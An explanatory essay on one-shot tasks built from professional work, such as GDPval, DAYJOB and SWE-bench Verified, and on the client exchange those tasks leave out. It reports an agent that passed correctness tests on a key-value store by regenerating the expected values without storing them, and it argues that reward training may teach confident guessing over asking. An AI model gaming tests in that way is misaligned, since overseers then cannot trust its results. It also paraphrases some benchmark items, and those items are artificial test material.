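# One-shot tasks made from professional work: what is lost when the model cannot ask the client, and attempts to restore the exchange

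## What is a one-shot task, and what does it leave out of professional work?

In a one-shot task, an AI model gets one fixed request, works without human replies and hands in a finished product for a grader to score. AI developers and their suppliers now build many such tasks from real professional work. They take a legal brief or financial model of the kind made for a client, write a request that could have led to it, attach the input files and decide how to score what the model hands in. The result is a converted task, and the memo, spreadsheet or contract that the model produces is the deliverable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known set of this kind, describes its tasks as precisely specified, one-shot and not interactive. Such tasks leave out the conversation through which a client and a professional usually settle what the work should be.

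### An invented example

Suppose the managing partner of a private engineering company sends an analyst a message asking for "a valuation of the company for the partners' meeting". She may want the value of the whole company, perhaps because the partners are thinking of selling it, or the value of a minority stake, because one partner is retiring and the others plan to buy him out. Suppose also that 60% of the clients who would send this analyst the same request mean the whole company and 40% mean the stake.

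The two readings can give very different values. A share in a small holding tends to be worth less than the same share in a large one, because a small shareholder cannot sell the company or change its management. HMRC's *CG37371*, a page of the UK tax authority's internal manual, gives this as a general rule. Another page, HMRC's *CG59562*, gives an example in which shares worth £100 each in a 75% holding may be worth only £20 each in a 10% holding of the same company. The figures are an illustration for tax inspectors, not measurements, but at those values the difference for a partner with 1,000 shares would be £80,000.

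Normally, the analyst writes back and asks what the partners have to decide. The client answers that a partner with a tenth of the shares is leaving. The analyst values the stake and sends a draft. The client points out that the forecast still includes a contract the company lost in the spring, and adds that the partners would rather see a range than a single figure. The analyst corrects the forecast, works out a range and sends the final version.

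Professional rules make that opening question compulsory for many valuers. The International Valuation Standards Council's *International Valuation Standards* (2024) require the client and the valuer to agree the scope of the work in writing before the valuer completes the report. The scope must include the asset, the valuation date and any intended use. If the asset is a business, the valuer must also establish whether the job covers the entire entity or a shareholding, and whether the interest carries control, and assuming the likelier answer does not establish either.

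In the one-shot version of the same job, an AI system gets a request and a folder containing three years of accounts, a forecast and a list of shareholders. It has a spreadsheet program and a word processor. It cannot write to the client, because there is no client. It produces a memo and a spreadsheet, which a grader scores.

The task writer can specify the intended reading in the request ("value a 10% non-controlling stake as at 30 June, for a buy-out"), which removes the ambiguity. Or the writer can keep the client's sentence as it is and have the grader accept only one of the two readings. The model then has nobody to ask, so the best it can do is value the whole company, which is what the client meant six times in ten.

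Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to writing tests, firmly recommends the fuller request. Two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes, and the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. In the guide's example, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. This is sound advice for measurement, but a task writer who follows it removes the gaps in the request that a working analyst has to notice.

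### Agents, graders and rewards

An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running code or clicking through a website. The environment consists of the files, the tools, any simulated people and the grader. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the valuation task, it runs from the agent's first look at the folder to the finished memo.

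Graders of professional work often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a deliverable either meets or fails. One criterion might be that the memo states the valuation date, and another that the analyst subtracted the company's debt before dividing the value among the shareholders. The grader, frequently a second language model, checks each criterion and converts the results into a score. When that score is used to train the model that did the work, it is called the reward.

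Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change a model's behaviour. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a loop in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and developers use the scored attempts to update the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same loop for an earlier use, in which the score comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

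A model gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x) and receives reward R(x, y). Training moves the model's weights in the direction of the average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x), where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would make response y more probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this is the ordinary way of training a model to imitate a text, except that the texts are the model's own responses and each is weighted by its reward.

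Suppose the model makes eight rollouts of the valuation task and subtracts the company's debt in three of them, which score higher. After the update, the model is a little more likely to subtract debt on this task and probably on similar ones. The change is small by design, so habits build up over many tasks. In PPO, a common algorithm, the training objective stops improving once the probability of a response has shifted beyond a set factor, such as 20%.

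Two features of this process matter when the client is missing. The reward applies to the whole response, so an update can strengthen steps that no line of the rubric mentions if the response scored well. Some algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, and Barber and Denain point out that these learn nothing from attempts with identical scores. If all eight rollouts omit the debt, the model learns nothing about debt from comparing them. This kind of training can make a behaviour more frequent only if the behaviour appears in some of the attempts and scores better there than the alternatives.

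A benchmark is a set of tasks used to measure a model without changing its weights. A training environment also scores the model's work, but the scores are used to update the weights. The same request, files and grader can serve for either, and suppliers sell them for both, though one supplier's employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training material outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents GDPval as a way to measure models, but also reports that OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and that it did. A training environment doesn't have to be one-shot. Barber and Denain found that benchmarks typically consist of a single turn, while interest was growing in training environments where the agent and a user talk back and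 forth.

### Four things a request can lack

Sometimes the request lacks a fact, such as the lost contract. Another missing fact could be in the partners' agreement. IVSC notes that a company's documents may stipulate a pro rata valuation, in which a holding is valued as its fraction of the whole share capital, whether or not it carries control. If the partners have agreed to such a clause and the folder does not contain it, a minority discount is wrong however well it is argued. Missing facts are hard to spot. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a study of how models seek information, observes that an ambiguous request usually shows its competing readings in its wording, whereas a request that withholds facts gives no sign that they are missing, and a model can assume a likely value and answer confidently. The study uses "underspecified" only for requests that withhold facts. Other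 researchers apply it to any request that lacks information needed to do the work as the client wants it.

When several deliverables would all be correct, the choice between them depends on the client's preferences. Only the client can say, for example, whether they want a range or a single figure, or one page or twenty. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) provides some evidence on how often people leave preferences out. It compared the first and final versions of queries that users put to deep research agents, which search for sources and write up an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query contained something that the first had lacked. Among those 176, the first query left out the scope in 45%, terminology in 37% and preferences in 33%, and about a fifth lacked more than one of these. The study concentrated on junior researchers, who may be worse than experienced clients at saying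 what they need. Its figures also exclude any preferences that users never wrote down.

A one-shot task also leaves out the work of stating the problem correctly. The 60/40 split is one example, since the client's sentence describes two different jobs. A request can also be clear and still describe the wrong job, as a real example from HMRC in the same line of work shows. Its inspectors fill in a form to ask the authority's share valuers for a figure. When they need a value as at 31 March 1982, they must ask about all the shares the taxpayer held on that day. HMRC's manual says that by far the most common mistake is to ask about the shares sold instead. A valuer who followed that request exactly would carefully value the wrong block of shares.

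An agent may know everything it needs and still lack permission to act. The analyst, for example, needs permission to call the retiring partner's accountant or send the draft to all the partners. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working from incomplete requests, counts requests for both information and permission as clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with differing habits. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked something in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first and 16% of cases where the user had told them to act. Most of these questions were requests for confirmation. The agents were following instructions about consent, which is no evidence that they would notice a missing contract, so there is reason to count requests for permission separately from requests for information.

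Benchmark builders tend to sort the gaps by which part of the specification is missing or unclear. *LHAW* (2026) arrived at goal, constraint, input and context after an analysis of failures on 33 tasks, and *AM-Bench* uses goal, context and constraint, each either ambiguous or absent. These schemes suit someone who makes test cases by cutting pieces out of complete requests. Sorting by fact, preference, problem and permission instead reflects what the client would have to do to fill the gap. She may be able to supply a fact in one line, but if she has misunderstood her own problem, she may not have the answer when the analyst first asks.

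### Asking before the work and revising after a draft

Before the work begins, the analyst can ask the client about things she already knows. Answering takes her a minute and can save the analyst from building the wrong valuation. Later, she can correct a draft based on what she notices when she reads it. The client in the example could have mentioned the lost contract at the start, but she only thought of it when she saw it in the forecast.

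In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between a software project's stated requirements and what its stakeholders intend. Stakeholders are the people on the client's side whose facts, wishes or authority bear on the work. The gap can come from omission, ambiguity, conflict or change, and the paper argues that in many cases stakeholders discover what they want only by using the product. For example, someone may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Asking at the start might not have revealed this, since nobody had thought of it yet. The paper supports its argument with reasoning and examples, but doesn't estimate how many requirements surface this late. Its account fits one-shot tasks rather well, because the agent can revise its memo repeatedly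 but nobody will amend the request.

OpenAI lists the lack of consultation before the work and the lack of revision after it as separate limitations of GDPval. A lawyer, for example, may have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, and may have to revise the brief after the client's feedback. Valuation practice also provides for both, since IVSC requires the parties to agree in writing on any change of scope before the valuer finishes.

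Agents can also ask questions partway through the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions during workplace tasks with incomplete instructions. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These questions still come before the client has a draft to react to, but by then the agent may have spent half its effort on a wrong reading of the task. A simulated client who answers questions but never reads a draft would restore only the part of the exchange that comes before the draft.

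Leaving out this exchange may be a harmless simplification. Students learn to value companies from textbook problems that state everything, and they learn to handle clients later. A model trained on complete requests might likewise learn the craft, while developers teach it to ask questions by other means. But reinforcement learning could also discourage asking. If the request is vague and the grader accepts one reading, a model that values the whole company without asking earns the reward whenever that is the accepted reading, while a question to an absent client earns nothing. The model could then learn to deliver a confident document whatever the request leaves out. Judging whether the missing exchange only simplifies the exercise or changes what models learn requires knowing how often task writers leave such gaps in place, and what models trained this way do when a client is there to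 ask.

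## What does the back-and-forth with clients and supervisors do in real projects?

Clients and supervisors use the exchange to supply missing facts, correct the statement of the problem, work out what they want, set the limits of the job and approve the result. Software engineers call this work requirements engineering, and it has become a field of its own partly because many finished systems fail to meet their customers' requirements. In *Requirements Engineering*, a 2000 survey of the field, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook explain that specialists speak of "eliciting" requirements and avoid the word "capture" because it would imply that the requirements already exist and an engineer can collect them by asking the right questions.

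In real projects, some requirements exist before the project starts and clients work out others during it, in proportions that are hard to establish. The writer of a one-shot task can gather all the existing requirements and put them in the request, so the model misses only the practice of asking for them. But even the fullest opening request leaves out the requirements that clients would have worked out during the project.

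### Facts nobody thought to state

Some facts go unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it later. The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but its program no longer stored the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them whenever a test requested them. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to require the store to keep what its users gave it. Asking questions at the start would probably not have helped, since few engineers would think to ask about this, but a colleague reading the code would have objected at once.

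Other facts go unstated because the people who know them cannot put them into words. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook note that experts often have a lot of tacit knowledge they cannot reach by introspection, so what they tell an analyst may not match what they do. An accounts clerk might describe the official procedure for paying an invoice and leave out the phone call she always makes first. The survey lists several ways to address this, such as asking people about the tasks they currently perform, having an expert think aloud while working, or spending time in the workplace to watch.

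Professionals also learn which facts are worth asking for. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, gave nine industrial designers with five to 20 years of experience two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The researchers prepared information sheets on topics such as materials, the client's views and a survey of passengers, and handed over a sheet only when a designer asked about its topic. The designers asked a fairly standard set of questions, such as what the company was capable of and how much it could invest. They seemed to be comparing the job with a typical project and looking for surprises. Students who had done the same assignment in an earlier study instead tried to absorb everything.

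The habit did not always give the professionals an advantage. Newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, and all nine designers and all 21 students thought of collecting them separately. In a one-shot task, the writer has usually chosen which sheets go in the folder, so the model gets the newspaper statistic without having to ask what is in the bins.

### Finding out that the request aims at the wrong problem

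Nuseibeh and Easterbrook count finding out which problem needs solving among the most important goals of elicitation. For example, in the 26th minute, one of the train designers thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He asked whether that fell outside the assignment, and remarked that assignments are often too narrow. Then he realised that the train's toilets already worked this way, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails. He decided to change that as well, and began designing a container that would suck in litter and compress it. After some sketching, he asked to confer with Dutch Railways about his interpretation of the job.

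Five design teachers who were also practising designers gave his concept the highest score for creativity and the second-highest overall. Their scores cannot show whether the railway, which had asked about litter, would have welcomed a proposal about its toilets. This is presumably why he wanted to talk to the railway.

Dorst and Cross concluded that designers develop the problem and the solution together. A partial understanding of the problem suggests an idea, and working on the idea changes how the designer sees the problem. They call this co-evolution, a term from an earlier model of design. Their study was small and done in a laboratory, but *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* also found regular episodes of co-evolution in a design team's work, often started by the team leader. But a critical review, *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, found that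 researchers use the term for a range of distinct concepts.

The train study also suggests that designers can correct a badly stated problem without a client. They reinterpreted the assignment using only sketches, information sheets and an experimenter who answered questions. An agent working alone could do some of this, but a professional who has reinterpreted the problem still has to persuade the client. Paton and Dorst (2011), in *Briefing and reframing*, studied how experienced designers do this at the start of a project. These designers draw out how the client sees the situation, recast it in a more workable form and try to get the client to adopt the new version.

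Supervisors can also correct how a problem is framed. Donald Schön gives an example from an architecture school in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). A student named Petra has spent several weeks on the early design of an elementary school and is stuck because the shape of her building will not fit the slope. Her teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her sketches and draws as he talks. He thinks the slope is too irregular to give the building its shape, so he tells her to impose a regular geometry on the site and depart from it later where she needs to. He then draws her L-shaped classrooms stepping down the hill in intervals of about five feet, which leaves sheltered nooks roughly as high as the tallest child.

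The review takes about 20 minutes, and Petra agrees that the new version makes much more sense. She had been working hard on a problem that Quist did not think she needed to solve. Without the review, she might have produced many more drafts of a building that didn't fit. The case shows that a review can redirect a student's work, but Schön chose it to illustrate a theory and it includes no comparable student working without a teacher, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviews have this effect.

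### What clients learn from drafts

Krentsel and colleagues point out that people can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. This is one reason to show clients something early. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook recommend prototypes when the requirements are very uncertain or the engineer needs early feedback, and suggest using them to provoke group discussion. In architecture, *Dynamic briefing for building design*, an article in the construction wiki Designing Buildings, cites research findings that clients often cannot describe their needs until a designer probes them in depth.

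Schön gives a more extreme example in Bennett (1996), *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, an interview about design. 3M developed Scotch Tape for mending books, but customers used it to wrap packages, hang posters and put their hair up in rollers. The company watched what they did, rethought the product and brought out versions for setting hair, binding splints and marking roads. Schön recalls that 20 or 30 businesses resulted.

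3M could hardly have learned all this by interviewing people about torn books. But it had many customers using a finished product, whereas one client reading one memo will usually find something smaller, such as the lost contract in the valuation example.

In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, an experiment by Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, people worked on a design task under tight time limits, and those who could iterate did better than those who could not. The experiment tested revision, which an agent can also do alone, so it is not evidence that showing drafts to a client helps.

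### Setting the scope and getting approval

Another of the train designers struggled with the scope of the job. In the 20th minute, he noticed that the brief used the phrase litter "system", which seemed to include getting the litter off the train. He asked for more information and wrote down that the job covered the bin and the method of emptying it. He later decided to keep the existing emptying method, and then dropped the idea of building the bin into a seat because he was running out of time. His concept got the highest overall score of the nine.

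He could change the scope like this because nobody was paying him for a particular result. On a commercial job, each of these decisions would affect what the client gets and perhaps the fee. Park-Lee and Person interviewed 19 industrial design consultants in Finland for *Briefing Beyond Documentation* and found that settling the brief is closely tied to selling the work. Some early conversation is therefore bargaining, which a simulated client who only answers factual questions would not reproduce.

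Approval matters most when requirements conflict. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a system that must respond very quickly and also encrypt every request, with no indication of which takes priority. An engineer can measure how much the encryption slows the system, but someone with authority over the system has to choose. Several people may have that authority, and they may disagree. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook describe a negotiation method for identifying what each stakeholder needs to consider the project a success, and then managing the project so that everyone gets it. In such a case, the answer does not exist until the stakeholders negotiate it, so an analyst could not find it by questioning them one at a time.

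Even a signed approval does not prove the requirements are right. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook compare requirements to scientific theories, which observation can refute but never prove. On that view, a good reviewer looks for cases where the stated requirements would produce something the client doesn't want.

### When requirements surface in real software jobs

These cases show what the exchange can do, but not when it happens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some figures on timing in *SWE-Clar*, a benchmark based on paid jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. While building it, they analysed the recorded conversations between clients and freelancers to see when requirements missing from the first request became explicit. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total and had at least eight milestones and 20 messages. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, processed the conversations, and two reviewers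 with industry backgrounds checked the resulting tasks for consistency.

On average, 69.2% of a conversation's missing requirements had appeared by the end of its first quarter, measured from the first visible message to the last. The researchers gave every conversation equal weight and left out those in which no requirement emerged after the initial request.

If the requirements had appeared at a steady rate, the figure would have been 25%. Most of what the first request lacked therefore came out early, and a freelancer who asks good questions at the start can probably recover much of it. The analysis does not separate requirements that clients volunteered from those they gave in answer to questions, so it does not directly measure how much asking helps.

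If an exchange runs over 20 weeks, its first quarter lasts five, and by then the freelancer may have delivered something and received the client's feedback. Li and colleagues warn that timestamps alone do not show when the building work began or whether the client remained available afterwards. The 69.2% may therefore include requirements that clients noticed only after seeing an early version.

The other 30.8% of the requirements came later. The percentage counts them all equally, though some may have been trivial and others may have forced the freelancer to rebuild half the program. When a client changed a requirement, the analysis used the final confirmed version, so it doesn't show how often clients changed their minds. The researchers also excluded design-oriented jobs because these are difficult to evaluate objectively. Clients may well learn more from drafts in design work, which would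 make the share of late requirements higher there.

### How much of the back-and-forth is waste?

A sceptic could object that most of this exchange only makes up for bad briefs. If clients can state 69% of the missing requirements in the first quarter, perhaps they could have stated many of them in the first message. *What's the Brief?*, an article on graphic design, likewise says that an incomplete or unclear brief invites misinterpretation, but it also finds surprisingly little research on briefs.

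The cost of late corrections strengthens the sceptic's case. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook report evidence that misunderstood or omitted requirements become more expensive to fix as a project goes on. The software engineer Barry Boehm estimated in 1981 that a late correction could cost up to 200 times as much as one made while the engineers were still working out the requirements. His estimate is an upper limit from an earlier era of software, and it doesn't measure how often late corrections happen. The expense is also as much a reason to ask questions early as to write a better brief.

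Construction researchers have thought about this question more than most, because redoing work on a building site is expensive. *Lean Design Process Tools Techniques* treats iteration in building as rework, a form of waste, but notes that designers often need incomplete or provisional versions to understand the problem and the alternatives. In *Positive Vs. Negative Iteration in Design*, Ballard (2000) counts a round of iteration as waste if the team could have eliminated it without losing value. Ballard also distinguishes errors from failures. If a design fails for lack of knowledge that nobody yet had, the designer has made no error.

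The valuation example contains a round of each kind. A better brief would have mentioned the lost contract, but the partners' preference for a range may have formed only when the client saw a single figure. Ballard's test is hard to apply here, because a client who has seen the draft may sincerely believe that she wanted a range all along. The same problem makes it hard to estimate reliably what share of revisions better briefs would prevent.

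Longer briefs would not obviously solve the problem either. All nine train designers read the same written brief and interpreted it quite differently. This was partly because the researchers had left a natural amount of vagueness and inconsistency in the information sheets, but real clients are vague and inconsistent too. According to Nuseibeh and Easterbrook, some specialists had come to believe by the end of the 1990s that trying to write complete and consistent requirements was futile. Ballard's proposals for reducing waste include handing over work in smaller batches and set-based design, in which a team keeps several options open for longer. Both change how people exchange work without relying on a perfect brief.

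A task writer who starts from a finished project can put everything the client knew at the outset into the request, and little is lost except the model's practice in asking questions. This probably covers a good part of the exchange, but not the part in which clients work out what they want by looking at the work. If the writer also includes what the client learned from the drafts, the model gets a much better-informed client than the original professional had.

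## How does a finished piece of work become a gradable task, and where does the conversation drop out?

To turn finished work into a task, a builder chooses a job, rewrites the request, decides which files to include, decides how to grade the result, checks that the files contain enough to do the job, and runs the agent with nobody to answer its questions. Some of the exchange with the client is lost at each step. Builders skip jobs that depend on talking to someone. For the jobs they keep, they write many of the client's answers into the request or the files, and the rest of the exchange is lost when the agent starts work alone.

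Neither GDPval nor DAYJOB lets the model ask questions. GDPval gives it a long, complete brief, while DAYJOB, which the data company Surge AI launched in September 2026, gives it a folder of documents and a short message like one a colleague might send another.

### Choosing the work

Task builders often start from finished work. Every task in Agents' Last Exam, for example, began as a project that an expert had shipped, according to *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), a page by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark. A finished project shows that the job is possible and gives the builder an example of a good result. But the deliverable also reflects what the client said during the project, including remarks that nobody wrote down.

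For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who built 1,320 tasks from work in their own occupations. The researchers included only occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, and excluded tasks that involve communication between individuals, extensive tacit knowledge, personal data or proprietary software. The 44 occupations still include social workers, estate agents and customer service representatives, who spend much of their day talking to people. The tasks can therefore include writing a social worker's report but not conducting the interview behind it. Some tasks may never have had a client, since OpenAI says a deliverable can be either a real piece of work or one constructed to resemble it.

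Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from freelance jobs, mostly by buying past projects from freelancers on Upwork for an average of $41 each. Under their published selection rules, the work must not inherently require interaction with clients, which excludes tutoring, for instance. One freelancer must be able to complete it alone, and it must not involve testing a service that the client runs. Before collecting any projects, they dropped whole categories, including coaching, recruiting, project management and customer service, which left a little over 40 of Upwork's 64 categories.

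Mazeika and colleagues don't say which rule excluded each category, and they dropped several for reasons unrelated to client interaction. They left out content writing, for example, because AI systems could already do many of the projects. The list of dropped categories therefore doesn't show how many jobs the benchmark lost because they needed a client. The rule on interaction excludes only work that inherently requires it. A designer might exchange a dozen messages with a client about a logo, but logo design doesn't count as inherently interactive, so the logo can go into the benchmark. The messages are dealt with at the next step.

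### Rewriting the request

GDPval requests are long because they contain much of what a professional would otherwise have to find out. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) found in *DAYJOB* that requests in GDPval's "gold subset", the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, average 337.2 words, and the shortest has 100. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. They had removed details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result, which a junior employee would normally get from a supervisor.

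Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out the full context of a task often takes effort in real life. Their graders, professionals in the same occupations, rated 89.07% of the gold subset as well specified, 8.28% as underspecified and 2.66% as overspecified.

These ratings are good evidence that GDPval's tasks are fair to the model, but weak evidence that its requests are typical of what clients write. "Well specified" meant that the instructions matched the clarity and detail the graders would expect in real work, but the graders may have been thinking of a properly written assignment rather than the email that usually comes first. They had also seen finished deliverables for the same request, and a request tends to look clearer to someone who knows what it led to.

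The builders ask clarifying questions themselves. When a brief was unclear or a file was missing, Mazeika and colleagues went back to the freelancer who had done the job. They then arranged every brief under the same three headings (the work, the material provided and the deliverables), keeping the client's phrasing where they could. GDPval's task writers revised each task in a similar exchange with reviewers, who commented on it an average of five times. Both benchmarks thus rely on a back-and-forth that ends before the model sees the task, and the model gets only the result.

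DAYJOB's requests are much shorter, averaging 48.9 words in healthcare and 80.7 in finance. The shortest healthcare request asks only for "a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M". An M&M is a morbidity and mortality meeting, where clinicians review cases that went badly. The request leaves out who will attend, what they already know and which part of the case they want to discuss. A new employee would probably ask about these things. Finley and colleagues instead begin every request with a preamble telling the agent to infer its role, its workplace and the deliverables from the files, and to produce the best-supported output it can without asking for clarification.

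DAYJOB thus brings back the vagueness of real requests, but not the chance to ask what they mean. It is a useful test of whether an agent can work out from documents what a colleague wants, though it gives no credit to an agent that would sensibly have asked.

### Freezing the files

An available client can send more documents during the work, but a task builder has to decide in advance which documents to include. Finley and colleagues give the agent an average of 19.8 files in healthcare and 25.7 in finance, compared with 1.19 in GDPval's gold subset, and they deliberately include irrelevant and outdated files. In one urgent-care task, seven of the nine PDFs are administrative forms.

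Some of the files are records of conversations. One finance task includes a bank memo that gives a borrowing rate of 3.25% and a screenshot of a later chat message in which the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. An analyst in the office might have learned of the change by asking whether the memo was still current. The agent cannot ask anyone for more information, but it can still learn of the change if it opens the screenshot and notices that the message is more recent than the memo.

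Experts may also create the files for the task. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a post about a later set of 50 tax tasks, explains that tax specialists start from situations in their own practice and develop the supporting records, the expected outcome and the grading criteria. In one task, the client runs a company that services silos and assumes it operates only in Alabama, but the log of its work crews shows jobs in five states. The log is in the folder from the start, whereas in a real engagement the adviser might have had to ask where the crews go before anyone thought of sending it.

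Builders keep the files fixed mainly so that everyone gets the same task. Mazeika and colleagues say they aimed to make each project self-contained and reproducible. Finley and colleagues block access to the web and publish a digital fingerprint of each task's files so that other researchers can check that their copies are identical. To protect privacy, Mazeika and colleagues also blurred clients' faces and replaced company names with invented ones. These changes would make it awkward to consult the original client, even if she were willing, because the task no longer quite describes her company.

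### Writing the rubric

Without a client to accept or reject the work, the builder needs another way to judge it. For GDPval's main results, professionals compared the model's deliverable with a human one without knowing which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took more than an hour on average. The professionals made nine comparisons per task for each model, so the 220 tasks required 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a year of full-time work, per model. If the same experts had also commented on a first draft, the time they spent might have nearly doubled.

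The experts often disagreed, even though they all had the same detailed request. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. If one grader calls a tie and another a win, their agreement is 0.5. Average agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between OpenAI's automated grader and the experts. If the request had allowed two different deliverables, the graders would probably have disagreed more, because they would also have disagreed about what the client meant, which is a good reason to settle the meaning before grading begins.

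Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project and found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They then asked evaluators to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, partly because many deliverables at the time had obvious errors. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects.

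The reasonable client can only accept or refuse the work, whereas a real one might say that the logo is nearly right but should be green. The original clients and freelancers may also have agreed on things that the brief doesn't include. In some projects, the human deliverable contained features that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the brief, so they used notes to tell the evaluators to ignore those features. The client may have asked for them halfway through, or the freelancer may have added them unprompted. Fewer than 20 projects have evaluator notes of any kind.

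DAYJOB grades each task with a rubric, with a median of 47.5 criteria per task in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion. In one finance task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on an investment fund, and a colleague asks whether anything in the pack should stop the reports from going out. One share price on a Bloomberg screen is in South African cents, but someone entered it as rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million.

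The agent has to find this error, put the overstatement at between $25.5 million and $25.9 million, and recommend holding the reports until the price has been corrected. Finley and colleagues specify that a memo fails this last criterion if it recommends releasing the reports as soon as someone confirms how the price is quoted. A careful colleague might ask something like "Can you check whether that's in cents before you send it?", but here that would make the agent fail the whole task. The strictness is arguably justified, because the screen in the folder shows the unit and leaves nothing to confirm. A rubric can treat a question as a fault when the files already contain the answer, and builders put some effort into making sure that they do.

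### Checking that the files suffice

For GDPval, a reviewer from the relevant occupation confirmed that someone else in that occupation could complete the task with the context provided. Mazeika and colleagues required that the brief and files be enough without outside information. DAYJOB's tasks went through three layers of expert review, which covered correctness, completeness and whether an agent could solve them.

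The check keeps the model from failing because it lacked information it could not have known. After the check, no task should remain in which the right next step is to ask the client. If a reviewer finds one, the builder can add the missing information or drop the task. GDPval's task writers revised their tasks until they passed, but OpenAI dealt with vague software tasks in 2024 mainly by dropping them.

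SWE-bench is a benchmark made from problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of the report and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a project in which 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks because the report was too underspecified to test a model on fairly, and 61.1% because the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these and other faults, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

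OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three developers reviewing it raised a serious objection, and acknowledges that this filter was probably too strict. The 38.3% is therefore best read as the share of reports that at least one of the three found too vague, even if the other two disagreed.

In one rejected task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The developers discussed it and decided to keep the setting but add a warning that it was unused and would be removed in a later version. The hidden test required that warning word for word. The agent could not see the discussion, so it would have had to guess both the decision and the wording.

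OpenAI was right to remove this task from a test of coding ability. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the verified one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. But the report was an ordinary question, which the developers settled by talking. Screening of this kind removes such cases, so a high score on the remaining tasks is no evidence that an agent can handle them.

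### Running the agent alone

After all this, builders could still let the agent ask questions, but they usually tell it not to. The standard prompt in the Remote Labor Index includes the sentence "Do not ask any questions." In an improved prompt for GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to mention any part of a task it could not solve, for instance because it lacked internet access, but still to come as close to a complete solution as possible.

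In DAYJOB, asking a question would also end the attempt. An agent acts through tool calls, which tell its software to do things such as open a file or run a program. Finley and colleagues end an attempt at the first reply that contains text and no tool call, so if an agent reads a chart and then only writes a question to the clinician, the grader finds no document in the folder. They had switched off the tool an agent would normally use to declare itself finished, so a message without a tool call serves as that signal. They do not present this as a penalty for asking. An agent can still put its questions in the memo it delivers.

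Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the launch leaderboard of September 2026, passing 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second in both, with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median of the 30 model configurations was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. These scores are low partly because an attempt fails if it misses one criterion. When Finley and colleagues counted attempts that met 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 62.4% and 58.3%. They did not run a version in which agents could ask questions, so the scores don't measure how many failures a question would have prevented.

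In one of the healthcare tasks, an urgent-care clinician asks for help interpreting a patient's lab results before sending the patient home on prednisone, a steroid, with "textbook Bell's Palsy". Bell's palsy weakens one side of the face, usually temporarily. The chart also mentions neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which together could mean a torn artery and a stroke. It does not record whether the patient could wrinkle their forehead or close their eyelids, which would help distinguish the two conditions because Bell's palsy usually weakens the forehead and a stroke usually spares it.

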